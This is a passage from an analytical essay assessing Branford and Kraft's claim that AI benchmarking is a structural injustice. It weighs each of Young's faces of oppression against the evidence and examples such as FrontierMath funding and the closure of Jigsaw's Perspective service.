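Branford and Kraft go further than Hartmann and colleagues and argue that AI benchmarking is unjust. They use the work of Iris Marion Young, a political philosopher who described five "faces of oppression", and find four of them in benchmarking:

- Exploitation means that one group's work routinely benefits another. Researchers compete to raise scores on popular benchmarks, and rich companies are best placed to turn the improvements into products.
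- Marginalisation means exclusion from useful participation. Laboratories without large computers can't compete, and work on languages that the main benchmarks leave out gets little attention.
- Powerlessness means taking part without a say in the rules. Researchers pursue targets that others set, and the public has to take the scores on trust.
- Cultural imperialism means that a dominant group's view passes for the neutral one, as when a whole field adopted Jigsaw's definition of toxicity.

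Young called an injustice structural if it arises, without anyone having to intend it, from many people following accepted rules, each for defensible reasons. The philosopher Maeve McKeown calls a structural injustice "avoidable" if powerful agents could end it and don't, as with homelessness in rich states. Branford and Kraft think benchmarking belongs in this category because large technology companies could change the system but continue to profit from it.

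Their most striking cases involve choices by identifiable people, which ordinary rules about disclosure are enough to condemn without this theory. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, and used it to advertise a new model in December 2024. OpenAI and the benchmark's maker, Epoch AI, had agreed to keep their partnership secret until then, and OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has said that the team behind Llama 4 "fudged" its results a little by using different models for different benchmarks.

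The theory fits the neglect of smaller languages better. A team that tunes its model for English benchmarks wrongs nobody in particular, but if every team does so, Yoruba speakers get worse software. It is unclear how much of this is due to benchmarks, because companies also have more English text and more customers paying for English products. Kraft's earlier study counted who appears in benchmark questions but didn't test whether the imbalance affects models.

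To assess the argument about small laboratories, we have to compare the present with a world without benchmarks. Training a leading model would be just as expensive there, and a small team would have to persuade reviewers without a score to point to. Computational linguists adopted shared tests partly because reviewers had favoured their own schools of thought. Branford and Kraft reply that high costs seem unavoidable only because the field has accepted a narrow idea of progress. They are partly right, since a small team can do excellent work on abuse in one language that a leaderboard for general ability won't reward. But that team might be better off with a benchmark for its own language than with no benchmarks at all.

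Powerlessness is the weakest of the four charges when applied to researchers. Young used the term for people who take orders at work and get little respect, and contrasted them with professionals. Branford and Kraft extend it to professionals who must report scores they consider unimportant. These researchers face real pressure, but their position is very different from that of an annotator who loses pay for disagreeing with a client. Annotators fit Young's description well, though they face the same conditions when they label training data as when they label evaluation data.

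Large companies could reveal who funds a benchmark, publish their poor scores along with the good ones, and pay for tests in more languages. They are responsible for not doing so, whether or not "oppression" is the right word for it.

Kraft co-wrote both papers, so they don't count as independent support for each other. They also differ on who should be in charge. Hartmann and colleagues want a research field to own its tools, although they would involve affected communities in the definitions. Branford and Kraft want regulators to provide places where many kinds of people can debate and contest evaluations, and they want those evaluations to be local, specific to a use and regularly repeated. By that standard, a committee of three academic associations could reproduce the problem with different people in control. Local evaluation suits toxicity, where communities differ, but it is much less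 useful for finding out whether a translation program has improved since last year.

### The request to Jigsaw

Hartmann and colleagues asked Jigsaw to release the model versions for each language, the annotation guidelines and the remaining data on how scores were distributed. They also suggested that Jigsaw could temporarily fund a successor or hand the project to a group able to maintain it. The only alternatives Jigsaw mentioned in its closure notice were unnamed tools inspired by Perspective.

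As of early December 2026, there was no known public reply from Jigsaw, jointly governed successor or official archive. The 5.9 million scores that Hartmann's team collected are the main public record. Jigsaw could still publish its models and guidelines after the service ends, but outsiders have only until 31 December to collect more scores.
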